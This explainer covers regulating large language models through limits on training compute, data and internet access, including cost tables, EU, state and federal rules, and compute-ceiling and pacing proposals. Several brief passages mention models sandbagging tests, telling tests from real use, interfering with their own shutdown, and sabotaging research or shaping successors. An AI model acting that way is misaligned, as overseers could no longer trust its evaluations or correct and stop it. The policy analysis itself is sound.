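# Regulatory limits on training compute, training data and internet access for large language models

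## The three things a regulator can limit

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Governments worry about a few large harms in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, covers the use of AI to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

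A regulator who wants to reduce such risks can limit the amount of computation used to train a model (training compute), the data the model learns from, or the model's access to the live internet, meaning its ability to send requests to real outside systems.

### From raw text to chatbot or agent

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Press (2025) describes in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, a model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds at least tens of thousands. Software then samples one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. During training, the model predicts the token at each position in a passage from the ones before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and measures the size of the error, called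 the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

Developers start by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. They can also remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material at this stage. Even small models use large amounts of data. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing such datasets, lists Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, at 9 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion. A limit on training data applies at this stage, but a limit on a model's internet access does not, because the developer's own software copies the web pages before the model exists.

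Pre-training comes next and usually takes most of the compute. According to the International AI Safety Report, it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge of language and facts but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small model, gives a total of about 250,000 hours of chip time for the whole project. Post-training, the stage after pre-training, accounted for roughly 4,000 of those hours and less than 1% of the operations.

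Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), or have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed or that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning). Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that pre-training loss does not measure these gains. Post-training can improve a model substantially with little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, but cites estimates that post-training improvements can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The 1% figure predates current reasoning models, which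 need more training compute to learn to reason.

Developers also add new data during post-training, some of it written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The International AI Safety Report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Post-training can also involve internet access. To teach a model web search, a developer has to give it either real websites or an offline cache, a stored copy that the model can read without going online.

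Developers test the model between rounds of post-training and again before release. Some tests measure ordinary skill. Others, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes as dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether the model offers meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks, or can act beyond human control. When a test involves running code or using tools, developers can put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and must decide whether it has any route to the internet.

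After release, a model becomes part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several OpenAI models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a memory, a browser or control of a computer to take a series of actions toward a goal with little human oversight. An agent with live internet access can search the web, write and run software, or buy things, while a chatbot without tools can only show text to a person. If the developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can no longer recall it or decide what it connects to.

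Running a model also takes computation, known as inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute rules and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes an obligation on inference.

### Operations, speed and money

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, an explainer from the Austrian regulator RTR, counts 42 × 42 + 17.32 as two FLOP. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP.

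Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take more than 50,000 A100s, and in practice several times as many, because training runs achieve only a fraction of a chip's top speed. RTR estimates that a smartphone would need about 100,000 years to reach the same total.

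Current law uses three totals, 10^23 and 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the highest total is a thousand times the lowest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, puts the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

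To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the total by the number of operations a chip really performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of top speed that the run achieves. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Press uses a simpler rule of about $1 for every 10^18 operations, and adds that running costs may raise the bill by 50% to 100%. The last column below applies Denain and Wu's formula at the cheap and expensive ends of their ranges, for a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

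| Training compute | A model for comparison | At $1 per 10^18 FLOP | By the rental formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Llama-3.2-3B, 1.6 × 10^23 | $100,000 | $120,000 to $560,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | $10 million | $12 million to $56 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | $100 million | $120 million to $560 million |

Other estimates are similar. Heim and Koessler estimate $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic, while the European Commission estimates tens of millions of euros for 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, very close to the figure Press's rule gives. Small projects can pay more per operation. EngGPT2 cost about €500,000 for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, on chips that ran at roughly a fifth of their top speed during pre-training.

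These prices cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu found that such runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller companies in China. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

The table also does not rank models by ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. His statement appears in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家.

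### Why rules attach to a proxy

A statute that sets limits in FLOP can apply before a model is trained, even though compute is not the same as ability, and ability is not the same as danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that rules tied to a model's actual abilities and dangers would be more direct. But people often find out what a model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release. By then the developer has spent the money, and someone may have stolen or published the parameters.

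The International AI Safety Report warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because a rule made early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for more evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime.

So regulators look for a proxy, a quantity they can measure early that tends to track the one they care about. The practice is common outside AI. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and looks more closely only if it does. The Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

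Training compute can serve as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to increase the harm the model could do. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each of these correlations is imprecise. A skill can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

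Regulators can also assess models by measures other than compute. The EU's AI Act, as RTR summarises it, also directs officials to consider a model's parameters, the size and quality of its dataset, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many businesses and people use it. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), officials can measure training compute reliably, but it may track risk poorly, whereas statistics on how people use a released model may track risk well but are hard to collect. Definitions of "frontier" also differ in whether they rely on compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is within a year of the state of the art, while the California and New York statutes use the number of computing operations used in training.

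### Triggers, caps and limits on reach

A law can set a trigger threshold, above which duties such as testing, reporting or stronger security begin, or a cap, above which the activity is illegal. The EU's 10^25 line is a trigger. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not pose the risks the law presumes. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

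A cap needs a more accurate proxy than a trigger does. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should carry only cheap and reversible requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a trigger makes its developer do some paperwork and testing, while a cap prevents the model from being built. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a cap, at least where governments rely on the cap as their main protection. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold can restrain dangerous AI only if advanced models still require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and if any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless.

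A government can require developers to disclose what is in a training dataset, or forbid them to use certain material. It can also require them to log an agent's internet connections, or forbid those connections.

Compute and data are inputs to a model, so limits on them apply before the model exists. Their effect carries over to every copy, although later training can add abilities that the original lacked. A limit on internet access restricts what the model can reach and act on without changing its abilities. An operator can impose this limit on a finished model, when it is too late to limit the compute already used, but the limit protects only as long as whoever runs the model keeps it in place. Internet access can also weaken a limit on training data, because a model with a live connection may find a document online that it never saw in training.

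Views on which limits to use differ widely, though many are compatible. Heim and Koessler would use training compute as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes a compute ceiling at which governments would halt training. Sceptics of compute as a proxy for risk would rather attach duties to companies, demonstrated capabilities or particular uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one critic of the proxy, the researcher Sara Hooker, as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Advocates of data limits want developers to leave the most hazardous material, above all in biology, out of the training set. Advocates of isolation would keep models off the live internet, especially agents in training and testing, so that one that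 goes wrong cannot affect outside systems.

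## The case for training compute as a first filter

Examining every new AI model closely would be expensive for regulators and developers, and most models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Regulators therefore need a quick way to pick out the few that deserve attention. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for this purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes much the same case and also discusses how courts and agencies could use the measure. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

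### What makes compute useful to a regulator

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observed relationship between training compute and loss. Training with more compute tends to lower a model's loss and make it more capable, and the argument holds that more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler give two reasons for this last step. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and people also use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures affect more of them. Researchers dispute how well compute predicts capability in the newest models.

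Compute is also easy to count. A developer can calculate the total from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use, and the result is a single number that is comparable across chips and software. By contrast, data quality has many dimensions, and benchmarks go out of date as models improve. However, Pistillo and colleagues concede that the industry has no agreed standard for measuring and reporting compute.

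Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start training it, because large runs are expensive and companies estimate the total to plan their budgets. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the recitals of the EU's AI Act assume that developers allocate compute up front and so can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. A rule based on compute can therefore require precautions during training, such as stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

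Outsiders can check how much training compute a developer used without learning company secrets such as the model's design or training data. Cloud providers already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they have records that could confirm or contradict a developer's report. Claims about capabilities are harder to check because the inspector may have to test the model directly, and Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators yet have the expertise to do this.

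A compute threshold also spares small developers, because the cost of a training run rises in proportion to the number of operations. A threshold that costs tens of millions of dollars to reach leaves out almost all universities and start-ups. A low threshold can quickly stop excluding them. Pistillo and colleagues report that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with over 200 by mid-2024. Falling prices also make a fixed threshold easier for small developers to reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

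Finally, compute is hard to fake. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A benchmark threshold is easier to evade, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying skill. Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even so, Pistillo and colleagues describe several ways around a compute threshold. A company could combine the outputs of several models that each fall below it, account for its compute creatively, or use data centres in a country with looser rules. They mention proposals to monitor runs somewhat below the threshold and to add other criteria, such as benchmark scores or energy costs.

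Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. That fairly describes developers' motives, but it does not help the regulator much, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold thanks to a new algorithm escapes scrutiny whether or not its developer meant to avoid the law.

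### Why compute should start scrutiny and not decide its outcome

Heim and Koessler break the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to use to identify those models, what threshold to set, and what to require of models above it. The answers depend on one another. For example, a metric that is easy to measure gives developers legal certainty, but it is also crude, which limits what a rule can fairly require.

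On this view, a compute threshold is mainly a way to identify potentially dangerous models for the government and to make companies pay to test what their models can do. The test results then determine which safeguards a model needs. Some precautions, such as tighter security, can apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues similarly call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

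The case for starting with compute depends on the alternatives being worse at this early stage. Heim and Koessler consider several:

- **Risk estimates** address harm directly. But general-purpose AI has little historical data and a vast number of possible accident and misuse scenarios, so the estimates rest largely on expert judgment.
- **Capability evaluations** track risk better than compute does. They are also slow and costly, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Proving that a model lacks an ability is especially difficult.
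- **Effective compute** adjusts the raw total for improvements in training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A regulator would first have to choose a measure of performance on which to base the adjustment, and researchers do not agree on one.
- **Parameter counts** are simple to check, but developers can change them without changing capability much. Pruning, for example, removes parameters that contribute little to a model's output.

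Heim and Koessler conclude that capability tests should complement compute as a second step. They advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, though they consider it useful inside companies.

They also argue that most AI law should not depend on compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright or privacy as easily as a large one. Liability for harm already done should not depend on a threshold either. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that compute could still serve as evidence in such a case. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm might consider that the developer had trained an unusually large model. They do not cite a court that has reasoned this way.

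Any fixed threshold will need revision. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, since a smaller run can now produce the same capability, but also a reason to raise it, since more small companies can afford a run of a given capability and would otherwise face the rules. Regulators could also raise the threshold if experience shows that models just above it are harmless, or if society becomes better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler recommended that US officials review their threshold at least every couple of months. They also described a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the compute used to train the largest current model.

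Agencies rarely work that fast. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest that the US Congress let an agency issue a new threshold first and take public comments afterwards. They also cite a study that found US federal agencies were more likely to review a rule when the law set a clear interval for reviews.

The case for using training compute as a first filter is strongest for safe models above the threshold, since further testing can clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't trigger tests of them and a regulator may not learn of the error until something goes wrong. A law that relies on compute needs another way to cover those models.

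### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the first such threshold. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the parameters, and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order targeted future models. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

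California's 2024 bill SB 1047 used the same threshold. Pistillo and colleagues trace how its definition of a covered model grew more complicated as the bill advanced. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final version also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, and it added models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

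California has since enacted SB 53, which combines the 10^26 threshold with a revenue test for its heavier duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

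Two bills in Congress would set national rules. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts operations from the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then uses financial thresholds to sort developers into tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer would also have to register with the Commerce Department, follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequacy as a level of safety at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill fits Heim and Koessler's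 scheme well because it uses compute to determine which developers it covers and a separate assessment to judge whether their safeguards suffice.

The bill departs from their advice on updating the thresholds. The responsible official would have to review them at least every two years, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, but could only raise them. If better methods made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the thresholds.

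The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its compute threshold in dollars, covering AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists it as H.R. 9917. Companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

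At a price of $1 for every 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, it buys about 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25. If better chips kept doubling computing power per dollar every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy ten times as many operations after seven years, so a dollar threshold would correspond to more and more compute unless officials adjusted it. The bill would have them update its definitions every year. It also refers to the compute used to develop a system, without limiting the count to the final training run. That could matter a great deal, since final runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute.

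| Rule | What it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Indicative mark of 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's guidelines; no revenue test | Documentation, transparency, a copyright policy | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others; no revenue test | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
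| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations; annual revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
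| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations, including post-training | Report at each release, incident reports within 72 hours | Bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | As above, plus revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Registration, safety framework, annual audit | Bill, July 2026 |
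| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, with revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation | Bill, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth over $100 million; at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports within 15 days | Bill, July 2026 |
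| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu was still pressing for a vote, arguing that hacks by AI agents had made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### How the European threshold works

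The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller or more efficient version of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did.

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

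A developer on the first route has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when its model crosses the threshold or when it learns that the model will. Technology's Legal Edge notes that any attempt to rebut the presumption of systemic risk must rest on the model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler welcome the option of rebuttal because it lets better evidence override a crude measure. A developer whose rebuttal succeeds can drop precautions it has already taken.

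Without a successful rebuttal, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to reduce risks seems to go further than a first filter should. Heim and Koessler answer that the codes of practice, which explain how developers can comply, should make specific safeguards depend on the results of model evaluations.

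Designation deals with the opposite problem, a model that poses systemic risk although it used less compute. As the European Commission's *Article 51* page explains, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens;
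3. the amount of training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training;
4. the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
5. benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how well it adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
6. its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
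7. the number of registered end users.

The list contains most of the measures that critics of compute would prefer, but it does not weight them, and only the business-user criterion specifies a number. Heim and Koessler therefore expected the 10^25 threshold to matter most in the near term, as the most concrete way to classify a model. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year and further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to postpone.

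The Act can also apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the approach of the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these rules, a company would take on the systemic-risk duties if its modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Pinsent Masons. The office assumed that no existing modification was that large. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies use only internally.

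The EU began enforcing its rules on AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which can amend details of a law without a full new round of legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred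 to keep the question separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital law, part of which became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) in July 2026.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross the existing one, 10^25 FLOP, within months. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold since then. As more models cross it, the system depends more on the Commission's capacity to judge rebuttals one at a time.

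## The case for a ceiling on training compute

A compute filter is only as good as the tests that follow it. Some researchers doubt that any test can yet show whether a very powerful model is safe, and they want governments to forbid the largest training runs until one can.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of such a rule, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a much fuller text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead this agreement, which is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people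 know how to do so safely.

### Why stop before the model exists

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. Testing the finished model for dangerous capabilities also leaves a gap, because the tests cannot cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

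Tests may also reveal that a model is dangerous only after it has become hard to contain. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open-weight models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Governments could prevent a dangerous model by watching only the large clusters that could train it, but to contain one they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

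Models that can do AI research are a particular worry because merely running them could produce more efficient training methods, and each discovery would reduce the hardware needed to train the next dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the suggestion that governments should wait and pause later.

Heim and Koessler would attach only light, reversible duties to a measure as crude as training compute. Supporters of a ceiling reply that setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful technology for a while, whereas setting it too high might permit a disaster from which nobody recovers. If they are right, a crude measure is acceptable as long as governments set the ceiling cautiously.

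That reply depends on how likely the disaster is. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. A government that thought the risk was one in ten thousand could accept the whole argument about timing and still decide that the drawbacks of a ceiling outweigh its benefits.

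### Four proposals and their numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals: the two above, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). *A Narrow Path* is a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. *Keep the Future Human* is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants society to build powerful AI tools but not systems that are autonomous, general and smarter than humans.

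| Proposal | Bans training above | Oversight starts at | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100 chips allowed only in monitored facilities |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No figure | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
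| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, oversight from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, oversight from 10^18 |

The 10^25 ceiling is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict ban, but the proposal it comes from, which Koopmanschap helped write, gives the figure only as an example of an initial ceiling and says that crossing it would lead to closer scrutiny.

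At $1 for every 10^18 operations, the lowest ceiling would limit a training run to about $1 million of compute and the highest to about $1 billion. The proposals differ so much because they address different dangers and rely on different rules below the ceiling.

Scher and colleagues want to stop general progress towards superintelligence, including any system that could automate AI research. Since nobody knows how much compute that takes, they set the ceiling slightly below the training compute of strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models below the ceiling to be safe with the training methods of that time, and the margin allows for some improvement in methods. Between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using them, but the lower ceiling on post-training compute would prevent anyone from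 improving them substantially.

Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only by using approved techniques, and only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit on clusters supports these rules by making large secret runs slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

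Aguirre intends his much higher ceiling to prevent only a runaway superintelligence, and he assumes that plenty of danger remains below it. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to stop human-level systems that could still disrupt society. For those systems, he relies on licensing, safety standards and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. The strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

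Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including the compute used to run it. His speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, also applies to running models. He wants to limit how fast an AI system can think as well as how capable training makes it.

*A Narrow Path* proposes the same ceiling on total compute. By Aguirre's account, the system beneath it is more centralised, because one international body would carry out all frontier development. Al Ramiah and colleagues put more emphasis on revising the ceiling. Under their proposal, experts would lower it whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less compute, and would use a broad set of capability tests to judge by how much.

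The high ceilings look weak against the models of 2026. Even Grok 4 used only about half of 10^27 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^27 would not have stopped any model whose compute is publicly known, at least if it counted only training. If models below 10^26, such as some of Anthropic's frontier models that year, can already speed up AI research, that ceiling permits what Scher and colleagues most want to prevent.

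The low ceiling is much harder to police. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, while 10,000 would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside observers can mostly detect facilities of 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets sharply worse below that size. A government that lowers the ceiling for safety must therefore find clusters that are smaller and harder to detect.

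### Limiting research instead of single training runs

A ceiling on the compute used to train each model does not limit most of a developer's research compute, because final training runs use only a minority of it. Companies also increasingly use AI agents to run experiments and write code. A newer proposal would limit the share of a company's total compute that goes into improving AI.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded within days with a set of domestic policies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options, which they call tentative:

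1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to spend 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. To keep companies from passing off other work as safety research, auditors would check that they published nearly all the code and results.
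3. **A waiting period.** Companies could use a model for AI research only after some time had passed since its training ended, perhaps nine months.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger that each company creates, and the government would hold it below a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best of these if governments can carry it out well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it depends on subjective judgments, which a malicious or incompetent government could distort. A share of compute is easier for outsiders to check.

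The waiting period addresses a feedback loop. If a new model can help design its successor on the day its training ends, each generation can arrive faster than the last. Under a nine-month wait, researchers would always be working with older models. Lifland and colleagues add that the delay would postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company would try a much shorter wait of 14 days.

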